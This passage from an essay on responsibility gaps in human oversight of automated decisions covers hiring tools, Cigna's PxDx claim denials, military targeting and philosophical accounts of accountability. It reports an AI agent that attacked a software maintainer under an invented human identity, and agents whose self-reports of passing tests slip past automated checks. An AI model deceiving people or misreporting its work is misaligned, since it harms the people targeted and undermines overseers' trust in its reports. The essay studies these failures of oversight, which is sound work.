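Much of the later evidence supports Green, but not all of it. The participants in the heart study did better than the failing system would have done alone, so they caught some of its mistakes. A tenth of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study improved on the algorithm, and Virginia's judges protected young people from a policy that many would consider unjust. Whether oversight works depends on the comparison, and Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible tests. Under the first, the person and the tool together must do better than the tool alone. Under the second,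 they must do no worse than the person alone. In the first block of their experiment, the participants failed the first test. In the later blocks they passed it but failed the second, so their patients would have been better off if the hospital had switched the system off. The second failure gives Green's argument its force, because a hospital can't defend a tool by pointing to doctors whose work the tool has made worse.

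Defenders of oversight can reply that most of these reviewers lacked the conditions they needed to succeed. *Don't blame me* draws on work by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that reviewers must understand the situation well enough to see what is going wrong and must have real power to prevent it. Reviewers also need a clear idea of their job. The legal scholar Nicholson Price told Michigan Law that asking someone to double-check results for accuracy is a specific task, and that somebody should monitor how well the person and the AI perform together over time. Reviewers also need enough time for each case, and high caseloads can leave them too little.

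These conditions are demanding, and Price would stop relying on the reviewer where nobody can meet them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants developers to test medical systems with minimal supervision by clinicians, so that the systems are safe enough for clinics with no specialist to correct them. Experts would then audit random samples of the results. This approach, like reliance on blood tests, suits checkable facts better than hiring or sentencing, where an auditor would first have to decide which values the results should reflect.

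An organisation that relies on a reviewer can test whether she meets the conditions. Susan's company could slip ten rankings with known faults into her ordinary work, some with swapped files and others with a weight the directors had rejected. If she approved nine of them, the company would have little reason to treat her signature on other rankings as a check.

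## How speed and volume widen the gap

Susan's company might find that she catches most faulty rankings when she checks ten in a morning and hardly any when she checks three hundred, even though her skill and authority are the same. Volume affects responsibility because it leaves less time for each decision, repeats one value judgement across many cases, and can cause harm that nobody would notice without adding the cases up.

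### Time, repetition and totals

Lack of time limits what a reviewer can know. Susan can see in thirty seconds that the tool ranked an applicant fortieth, but she needs six minutes to find the three years he spent caring for his father and ask whether the tool should have marked him down for them. Her company could solve this problem by hiring more reviewers.

More reviewers would not solve the problem of one judgement being repeated across many decisions. Suppose candidates A and B are the last two applicants for a job at each of 100 companies. A is better on skill and B on continuity, and A wins only if skill has a weight above two thirds. If the recruiters decide for themselves, and half of them weight skill that heavily, A and B get 50 offers each. If all 100 companies buy a tool that gives skill a weight of 0.7, A gets every offer, even if each recruiter confirms that the tool added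 up the scores correctly. The tool's judgement is no worse than that of half the recruiters, but it shuts B out of a whole line of work, so it needs a better justification than one recruiter's opinion would. Governments can repeat a judgement on an even larger scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one faulty income calculation to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

Some harms can't be seen in any single case. Suppose a tool cuts carers' chance of an interview from 20% to 17%. If 10,000 carers apply, 300 lose an interview. But the tool rejects 8,300 carers, and 8,000 of them would have been rejected anyway, so any particular rejection probably had nothing to do with the bias. A recruiter who handles 50 of these applications would interview eight or nine carers instead of ten, and chance alone often makes that much difference. She could spend an hour on each file and find nothing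 wrong. Her employer could find the pattern by comparing carers with similar applicants across all its records, so not knowing about the bias may excuse her but not the company.

### Approving more than anyone can check

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, model the shortage of time. They have in mind software companies where AI agents write changes to a program, automatic tests check the changes, and a person has to approve each one. Let G be the number of decisions that need approval in a given time. Let H be the reviewer's verification capacity, the number she can properly check in that time. While G is no greater than H, she can understand everything she approves. As G rises above H, she has less time for each decision. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that there is some ratio τ beyond which, when

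G > τH,

checking stops influencing what she approves. She continues to sign, but she relies on substitutes for understanding, such as a green tick from the automatic tests.

They define a "responsibility vacuum" for a decision D as follows, where E stands for any person or other entity:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D)).

An accountability gap exists when a decision is made and nobody had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is the formal right to make the decision, whatever the person knows. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision is based on and how it could go wrong, well enough to justify holding that person responsible. The definition covers only decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong.

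If Susan needs six minutes to review an application properly, her verification capacity is 80 in an eight-hour day.

| Applications a day | G/H | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 160 | 2 | 3 minutes |
| 800 | 10 | 36 seconds |

When 800 applications arrive in a day, Susan has authority over all of them but can review at most 80. The engineer who fitted the weights might be able to explain every score, but he has no authority to reject anyone. Unless someone else has both the authority and the capacity to review the rest, at least 720 of the day's decisions have no one who can answer for them. The company's records would not show which ones, because Susan's approval looks the same on all 800.

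Anyone investigating a mistake would struggle to find a person who had understood the decision. In Romanchuk and Bondar's account, the reviewer relied on the tests, and the tests may have depended on the agent's own report that it had finished. One of their examples is a short program that accepts any output containing "tests: pass", whether or not anyone ran a test.

They also argue that adding automatic checks makes the vacuum worse. A reviewer with 36 seconds will look at whatever is quickest to read, so ten green ticks beside an application will draw her attention away from it. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence of how large the effect is. A check that catches real mistakes could be worth having even if it makes the reviewer less attentive.

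Nobody has measured the threshold τ. Romanchuk and Bondar reply that their argument works as long as τ exists, because for any fixed H, the number of decisions can grow until G/H exceeds it. This proves that the time for each case can become arbitrarily short, but not that review goes through what they call a "phase transition", collapsing suddenly at some point rather than getting steadily worse.

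Reviewers also don't have to divide their time equally. Susan could spend just under ten seconds on each of 740 clear cases and still have six minutes for each of the other 60. But she would struggle to tell which cases were clear. If she relied on the ranking, she would pass quickly over the carer the tool had placed near the bottom.

Random sampling avoids this difficulty. Suppose 40 of the 800 recommendations are wrong. If Susan properly checks 80 applications chosen at random, she should find about four mistakes, and her chance of finding none is below 2%. Four mistakes would be a good reason to hold back the whole batch. She still could not tell an applicant outside the sample why the tool had rejected him, but she could answer for the decision to release or stop the batch, because she would have the authority and enough information to make it.

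Romanchuk and Bondar list putting someone in charge of whole batches as a remedy, along with limiting the number of decisions and openly letting the system decide while the organisation bears the liability. But their claim that individual responsibility becomes impossible at scale assumes that nobody has such a role. The responsibility vacuum therefore results from how a company divides its work as well as from the number of decisions. They compare the situation to high-frequency trading, where no one could review each trade and regulators eventually introduced circuit breakers, which are rules that halt a market. Someone can answer for such a rule without having understood every trade that triggered it.

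Their definition also concerns something close to answerability, and people can be accountable without meeting it. A manager who knows that a proper review takes six minutes, and gives Susan 800 applications a day, can work out that she won't review most of them. He may deserve blame for the wrongful rejections that follow, even though he never saw the applications.

### Cigna and PxDx

A dispute over medical bills in the United States involves all three effects of scale. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), software that the insurer Cigna uses to review claims after treatment. It compares the codes on a doctor's bill with Cigna's list of the diagnoses for which it considers each test or procedure necessary. Former employees said that claims that didn't match went in batches to medical directors, who rejected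 them without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to reject 50 claims.

Internal documents showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in that period, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

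Cigna called the reporting misleading. It described PxDx as simple code-matching software that helps it pay doctors faster and applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles, that medical directors do review the mismatches, and that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. Cigna also stressed that no patient loses treatment, because the claims are for care already given, and that the savings go to its clients.

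The 94% figure is compatible with the reported refusals. If both figures cover the same period, the system handled about five million claims in two months and refused 6% of them. The accounts directly conflict on whether the medical directors reviewed anything. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Muney also said that refusing a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a doctor had to look at it, so paying a small bill was often cheaper than contesting it. This expense had protected patients with small claims. Once Cigna could refuse claims in bulk, it could apply a stricter view of medical necessity to bills it had previously paid without question.

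In 2014, Cigna's officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 for each refusal. They acknowledged in their presentation that patients would have "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Elsewhere, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 900 of the 17,800 patients would appeal, and the company would hear nothing from the other 16,900, even if it had wrongly refused them.

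Unlike the weight of 0.7 in Susan's tool, this value judgement was made by identifiable people who knew what they were choosing and had the authority to choose it. But a medical director signed the refusal letters. If the former employees are right, she had not weighed the patient's case, so she was the wrong person for the patient to ask for a justification.

More time might not have helped. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. Another Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

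Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director but that PxDx had decided instead. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, let part of the case continue. Cigna had argued that it kept the promise because doctors operated the system. Judge Dale Drozd answered that the plain language of the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage a judge mostly assumes that the allegations are true, so he ruled on what the plans meant, not on what Cigna's doctors had done. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the terms that entitled them to the money.

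The judge did look at evidence on one question, which was whether PxDx had reviewed the plaintiffs' claims. He concluded that it had not reviewed those of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal comes with a particular letter. These three had not received one, and they offered no evidence against the officer's statement. Their mistake shows how little a person may be able to learn from a refusal about how the decision was made.

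In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. The label matters little, because the list of codes that the software applies contains a judgement about which patients need a test.

By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and they proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a larger class of patients. The trial was set for November 2027 under the existing schedule. A similar suit was under way in Connecticut. No court had yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims or whether its use of PxDx broke the law.

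### Why uniform decisions can be easier to check

A defender of PxDx could argue that the old system was harder to hold to account. If 50 doctors each use their own judgement about vitamin D tests, an auditor has to sample the work of all 50, and may find 50 slightly different unwritten standards. With PxDx, she can read one list. Cigna says it covers the test for more than 200 diagnoses, and an independent specialist could compare them with the medical evidence in a day or two. If the specialist found a diagnosis missing, Cigna could add it, rerun the old claims and pay everyone it had wrongly refused.

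This strong argument also applies to Susan's tool. An auditor can give the tool the same application with and without a career break, but a recruiter would remember the first version. Obermeyer and colleagues greatly reduced the bias in health-care software by changing what it predicted, whereas correcting a single rule could not have removed the differences between Kentucky's bail judges.

But somebody with access to the records and the power to change the rule has to do the audit. Cigna tracked how many PxDx cases each medical director handled, but the public learned the totals from journalists. An audit of the list would also miss some mistakes that a doctor could notice by opening the patient's file. The list might be medically sound and still lead to the wrong decision for a patient whose doctor entered the wrong code, or whose reason for needing the test had no code.

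Software that treats cases uniformly makes it easier for the deployer to detect repeated mistakes and harms that appear only in the totals, but it does less for a person whose case is unusual. An organisation that decides quickly therefore has less excuse for not knowing its error rate, and more reason to offer a proper individual review to anyone who asks.

### Targets in Gaza and Iran

In war, people harmed by a mistake may have no chance to ask for a review. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military rejected this description, saying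 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of the system after checking several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Sampling like this can restore responsibility for a batch, because anyone who approved the list on that basis knew roughly how often it was wrong. That person is easier to hold to account than an officer with 20 seconds for each name. However, an insurer can correct a mistake by paying a claim late, while no later audit can undo a death caused by an error on this list.

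American forces used Maven, a targeting system from the company Palantir, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The 86 seconds is only the average interval between strikes, whereas the 1.2 seconds at Cigna and the 20 seconds in Gaza are the times that reviewers reportedly spent on a case. Military teams work in parallel, so they could have spent much longer than 86 seconds on each target. If 50 teams shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and with 200 teams each would have had nearly five hours. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. To calculate the review time, an investigator would need to know how many people checked the targets and when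 they started.

On the war's opening day, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline goes further than the Bloomberg investigation it rests on, in which officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review cited outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

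David Petraeus, the retired general in EconoTimes' headline, was stating his belief, not the result of an inquiry. Even if he is right that a human made the decision, that would establish only who had authority. Whether that person also had capacity depends on what the screen showed, how old the information was and how long anyone had to question it. If the intelligence was years out of date, a careful officer with an hour to review it might still have approved the strike, and the people who cut the staff or failed to update the records would bear more of the responsibility. If newer images were available but nobody had time to open them, the pace of the campaign would matter more, and more of the responsibility would fall on the commanders who set it.

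The public can't yet choose between these accounts. The military delayed its intelligence review of the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Newsweek* found that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Without those findings, nobody outside the government can question the people involved about what they knew.

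US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Romanchuk and Bondar would worry that another automatic check gives officers another reason not to examine targets themselves. But whether a building is now a school is a checkable fact, and software that compares every target with recent maps could catch mistakes that tired analysts would miss. It would be less useful for deciding how many civilian deaths a target could justify.

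### Agents that leave no moment for approval

A doctor who has 1.2 seconds for each claim still has a specific claim to approve, but when an AI agent does the work, there may be no specific decision for a person to approve. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe agents that repeatedly plan how to make progress on a task, take an action and observe the result. A company might tell such an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent rewrites the advertisement, decides where to post it, emails promising applicants with a two-day deadline and books interviews with those who reply. A woman who is looking after her father reads the email on the third day. She has lost her chance, although no person rejected her and none of the agent's actions looks like a rejection.

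The company could make the agent pause for a person's approval, but it would have to decide at which points. If the agent takes 60 actions for each of 50 vacancies and pauses before every action, Susan would get 3,000 requests, which would take her more than six working days at one minute each. If she approves only the final list of interviews, she won't see the woman who replied late. If she approves only the goal, she does so before anyone has thought of a deadline.

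Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concluded that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. They also warn that oversight can become overloaded before anyone can act. The company could instead set rules before the agent starts, such as allowing at least one week for replies. But to write that rule, somebody would have to realise that a deadline can disadvantage carers, which they could miss because a deadline looks like a scheduling detail.

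The company could keep a log of everything the agent did, and an auditor could search it for patterns more easily than she could reconstruct a recruiter's week. She might find that carers often replied on the third day. Auditing becomes harder when agents from several organisations deal with one another. If applicants also use agents to find jobs and answer emails, a good candidate might lose an interview because two programs misinterpreted each other's messages, and each organisation would have only part of the record. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures of this kind are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

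Software development, the setting for Romanchuk and Bondar's model, is one of the easier places to supervise agents because, according to Reid and colleagues, programs can check much of the output and mistakes show up quickly. In hiring, the company may never learn that it missed a good applicant, and she may assume that she replied too late.

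## Dividing responsibility among operators, deployers and developers

The woman who replied to the hiring agent on the third day could complain to Susan's company. The company might blame the agent's developer, since none of its own staff chose the two-day deadline. The developer might answer that the company should have given the agent better instructions. To settle her complaint, somebody has to divide responsibility among the people and organisations involved. They can easily spread it so thinly that nobody seems to have much, or put all of it on the person nearest the decision.

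### Many hands and moral crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government in 1980. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996 and added three other barriers to accountability. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as attributing harm to unintended bugs, blaming a scapegoat, and taking the benefits of a system while disclaiming responsibility for the harm it does.

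Sometimes the problem of many hands is only that outsiders don't know who did what, which better records would solve. In other cases, nobody did enough, or knew enough, to deserve much blame. Suppose the engineer who fitted Susan's tool knew that it marked applicants down for career breaks, but expected recruiters to correct for this. A director at her company knew that the recruiters had no time to do so, but assumed that the scores were fair. Neither knew enough alone to predict the unfair rejections. A complete record would show that both had fairly good excuses, but their two organisations should have made sure they talked.

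Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then applied them to OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent. One OpenClaw agent had attacked a volunteer who maintained an open-source project after he rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions that the questions test for in this case. They add that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. One such change could be requiring people to register the agents they run. *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on clinical decision tools, similarly attributes accountability gaps to poor management of shared responsibility, which hospitals can learn to improve.

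Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite mistake. She argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators made mistakes, but the designers had left them without the reading they needed, and the managers had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks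 to avoid shutting down the reactor.

Elish's examples also include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" because they had been slow to deal with icing on the speed sensors and poor pilot training. The ruling moved the blame from the pilots to the companies that had equipped and trained them, 17 years after the crash. Both companies said they would appeal.

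Susan would be a moral crumple zone if her company gave her 36 seconds for each application and then dismissed her over an unfair rejection. If she had an hour for each application and spent it on something else, the company could fairly blame her. To tell these cases apart, we have to know how much control she had, so Elish's idea is better for spotting a suspicious allocation of blame than for working out the right one.

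### Agency laundering

A company can also use a tool to make its part in a decision hard to see. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this with money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. In their simplest example, which involves no computers, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do so, but doesn't want a row with its teachers. She picks a committee whose members she knows will vote for abolition, and hands it the decision. When the teachers complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

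On their definition, a person launders her agency when all of the following are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. She gives another person, a process or a machine a causal part in what happens there.
3. She implies that its actions have a morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how large her own causal part is.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for events for which she is responsible.

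The last condition protects honest delegation. If the head of department had set up an ordinary committee because she believed in democratic government, she would owe her colleagues an explanation of why she did so, and she could give a truthful one even if she had guessed how the vote would go.

Rubel and colleagues find a similar contrast at Uber. To keep drivers on the road, its app used to tell them when they were close to their earnings goal for the day. This may have been manipulative, but Uber openly said what it was doing, so it wasn't laundering. The app also told drivers when to expect higher "surge" prices. Uber's former chief executive said that the market set those prices, although Uber had designed the pricing system and used its predictions to get drivers to work.

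A rejection letter from Susan's company could do the same. "Our system identified stronger candidates" makes the result seem like a discovery about the applicants, when it also depends on somebody's preference for skill over continuity. If the directors bought the tool because it would screen out people with career breaks, the case is like the hand-picked committee. If they didn't know it would do that, the case is less clear. Rubel and colleagues think that a party can launder its agency even if it was merely negligent. They apply this to Facebook, whose automated advertising system had offered advertisers a category of antisemitic users. Facebook replied that it had never intended or anticipated such a use. This stretches the comparison with money laundering, which is deliberate. But in both cases the applicant can complain that the letter leads her to question the software when she should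 be questioning the company.

In responsibility laundering, somebody is responsible but has made it look as if nobody is. There is no real responsibility gap, so the remedy is an honest account of who chose what.

### Meaningful human control

Several philosophers have proposed ways to divide responsibility that would avoid these mistakes. The best-known proposal began as a reply to critics of autonomous weapons, who doubted that having a human somewhere in the process was enough. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the demand for "meaningful" human control into a theory by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions for responsibility. Kozlovski explains that the "system" humans must control includes the people, rules and institutions around the software.

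The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change how the system behaves. Suppose the directors of Susan's company decided that caring for a relative should no longer count against anyone. If the rankings stayed the same and the recruiters went on approving them, the system would not be tracking the directors' reasons.

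A system can track a narrow reason and miss a broader one. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but does not respond to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, Susan's tool could rank people exactly by skill and continuity while the company's commitment to treating parents fairly had no effect.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for it. She needs suitable training, and the system has to make it practically possible for her to act, so a company can't meet the condition just by naming someone. Susan doesn't qualify now, but she might if the company showed her the weights, gave her six minutes for each file and let her suspend the tool.

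Tracking doesn't settle which values are right. Skill and an unbroken work history are both reasons to hire someone, and a tool responds to both whether its weight is 0.7 or 0.5. The theory also leaves open whose reasons count when the company, the developer and the applicants disagree. A more practical objection is that meaningful human control is a standard for designing systems. If Susan's company never trained anyone, the system was defective by that standard, but an applicant would still need another argument to show who should answer for the defect.

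### Taking responsibility

People sometimes accept responsibility that nobody could have forced on them. John Danaher called this "responsibilisation" when he wrote about tragic choices, and *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends the idea to a radiologist who defers to a system she cannot understand. She takes on responsibility that would otherwise fall to no one, without claiming that she was at fault or denying that there is a gap.

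Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that a person can choose to make herself answerable for harm caused by an AI system by declaring, after the harm has happened, that she takes responsibility for it. He compares this to a patient making it permissible for a surgeon to cut her by saying "I consent". The declaration doesn't make her blameworthy, but it allows others to demand an explanation and a response from her. Susan's manager could take responsibility in this way for the rejection of a carer, and she would then have to find out what the tool had done and tell the carer.

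The obvious weakness is that nobody has to claim responsibility. The people with the best access to the weights may have the most to lose by coming forward, while a junior recruiter might volunteer under pressure from her manager. She would then have agreed to be a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system she has little control over.

Trystan Goetze, also writing in 2022, argued that computing professionals should take responsibility for what the systems they build do, even when they are not to blame. Goetze thinks they are morally entangled with those systems in something like the way that a lorry driver described by Bernard Williams is entangled with an accident. The driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we would think badly of him if he felt no more than a bystander would, because he is connected to what happened in a way that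 a bystander isn't. The engineer who fitted Susan's tool would therefore have a reason to help correct it that a stranger with the same skills would not have.

Entanglement plausibly explains why the engineer shouldn't be indifferent, but it is hard to say where it stops, and whether it also covers the people who designed the tool's login page or collected photographs for the brochure. Goetze's account also fits people who feel that the work is theirs, and an engineer who spent two weeks on one component of a large product may not feel that way.

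Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, asks when anybody should fill a gap at all. He proposes six conditions:

1. The gap arises where there is a threat of more than trivial harm.
2. The gap was unavoidable, or there was good reason to allow it.
3. Somebody can still address the harm.
4. Doing so would achieve something that we want from responsibility, such as compensation.
5. There is a reason to call on a particular person.
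6. Nothing else would achieve the same good.

The second condition would exclude many cases like Susan's. If her company could have avoided the gap by asking for the weights before it bought the tool, it is presumably at fault in the ordinary way, so nobody needs to volunteer to take responsibility.

### Organisations as agents

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from those of its members. A vote among three directors shows how this can happen. Their policy is to buy a hiring tool only if it is both accurate and fair to carers.

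| | Accurate? | Fair to carers? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on the purchase, they reject the tool by two votes to one. If they instead vote on each question and apply their policy, they find the tool accurate by two votes to one and fair by the same margin, so the company buys it even though most of the directors think it should not. An applicant who asks each director why the company bought the tool will hear two of them say, truthfully, that they were against it. It makes more sense to ask the company, because its procedure produced the decision and it can change that procedure.

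List has since extended the idea to some AI systems. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher describes this as an attempt to eliminate the gap. List's work on companies is more useful for Susan's case. Her employer keeps records and will probably still be there after she leaves. It can also be at fault for what no single employee knew, as when it failed to bring the director and the engineer together.

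When the company is held responsible, the applicant doesn't have to find the director at fault first. Critics worry that individuals will hide behind the organisation, because a company may use its shareholders' money to pay for a mistake that one director made knowingly, and that director may have moved to a better job. But the director can still be held responsible too.

### Answering without fault

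Baum, Kiener and colleagues think that a person can owe an answer for harm even if she did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict offences in law, which require no proof of intention or negligence. Their example is the head of a research group who has an AI agent manage her correspondence. The agent handles dozens of messages an hour and declines requests that seem unimportant. It eventually turns out that the agent has cut a student off from supervision, although no single refusal looked harmful.

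Because she can't check every message, she sets rules before the agent starts. These state what the agent is for, what it may do without asking, what it should take into account, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She reads the records from time to time and revises the rules. She might realize from the student's missing supervision that she cares about mentoring more than her instructions implied.

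The student may demand an answer from the person who used the software, whatever the rules said. That person can justify what happened, admit that it was wrong and offer an excuse, or apologise. If the rules were sensible and the software ignored them, its provider must answer too. Baum, Kiener and colleagues deny that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided, so both the user and the provider may owe the student a full answer.

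David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that although the research leader had no chance to notice the particular refusal that did the damage, she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. In Kiener's view, taking precautions is already a way of responding to the reasons against that harm.

This reply depends on how broadly we describe the type of harm. Susan's head of recruitment had a chance to guard against "unfair rejections", but she may have had no real chance to guard against "carers missing a two-day deadline" if neither she nor anybody else had thought of it. If we describe harms broadly enough, somebody could have taken precautions against every one of them, and strict answerability then extends very far. Strict answerability is easier to accept because it requires only an answer.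 If the head of recruitment has to explain to the woman who replied on the third day how the deadline came about, and reopen her application, that is a small burden on someone who did her best.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues acknowledge that rules and logs can end up being just for show, and that their account doesn't settle who should pay compensation. They also limit the account to a single person supervising one or more agents. To apply it to Susan's company, we have to name a person, and the head of recruitment is the natural choice because she decides how the firm uses its tools.

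### Control and expected benefit

Gong proposed in 2025 that each party's responsibility should depend on how much control it has and how much benefit it expects. The idea of tying responsibility to benefit has a longer history. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* explains that some philosophers think those who benefit from an activity should bear some responsibility for it. An example is a company that profits from natural resources on which other people also depend.

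If responsibility follows control, it falls mainly on the developer. Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, notes that the people a system assesses depend on its developers' value judgements but cannot check them. She draws on the republican idea that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. An applicant who gets a fair score from Susan's tool is still at the mercy of whoever could change its weights. Maas recommends outside audits and designs that let people contest the results.

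If responsibility follows benefit, most of it belongs to Susan's company. If the tool cuts the time spent on each of 20,000 applications from six minutes to one, the company saves almost 1,700 hours of work. The developer gets its fee, and Susan gets the same salary as before, so her share of the responsibility is small on both counts.

If responsibility depended only on control, a company could reduce its share by never asking for the tool's weights. Considering expected benefit as well makes this harder, because the company can't so easily deny wanting the savings. But expected benefit seems a better guide to who should pay for the harm than to who did wrong. A recruiter who enjoyed rejecting mothers would deserve blame even if she gained nothing by it. Anyone who divides responsibility into shares must also answer the objection that responsibility is not a fixed total, so holding one party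 more responsible need not make another less so.

### Who answers in Susan's case

Suppose the tool ranks a carer fortieth because of his career break, and Susan rejects him. The accounts differ on who must answer to him for the values in the tool, for relying on it, and for rejecting him. Goetze wrote about computing professionals, so the table extends his idea to the other parties.

| | Choice of values | Reliance on the tool | This rejection |
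|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Someone who understands the weights and can get them changed | A manager with training and the power to stop using the tool | Susan, if she has the training and time to assess the file |
| Taking responsibility (Kiener) | The engineer, if he comes forward | The manager, if she comes forward | Susan or her manager, if either comes forward |
| Moral entanglement (Goetze) | The engineer and his colleagues | The director who bought the tool | Susan |
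| Group agency (List) | The developer, and the company if it adopted the weights | The company | The company |
| Strict moral answerability | The head of recruitment, and the developer if the tool can't follow her rules | The head of recruitment | The head of recruitment, even without fault |
| Control and benefit (Gong) | Mainly the developer | Mainly the company | Mainly the company, and Susan a little |

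Under nearly all of these accounts, the company or its managers must answer questions about reliance. The accounts differ most on who is responsible for an individual rejection, which is where organisations usually require a signature. Only the entanglement account makes Susan responsible for it without further conditions, and under that account she would have to help put things right but not accept blame.

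The accounts are also more compatible than they seem, because they concern different kinds of responsibility. Kiener and strict answerability identify people who owe the carer an explanation. Group agency and expected benefit are more useful for deciding who should compensate him. A sensible company could use meaningful human control to decide whom to train, name the head of recruitment as the person who explains the tool's decisions, and pay for mistakes itself. It would still need the developer's cooperation, because nobody at the company can explain weights that the developer keeps secret.

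### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented test of these ideas. The government wanted to find people who had been overpaid welfare because they had under-reported their earnings. It began a pilot in April 2015 and stopped using averaged income as the only basis for a debt in November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). That averages almost A$2,000 per person.

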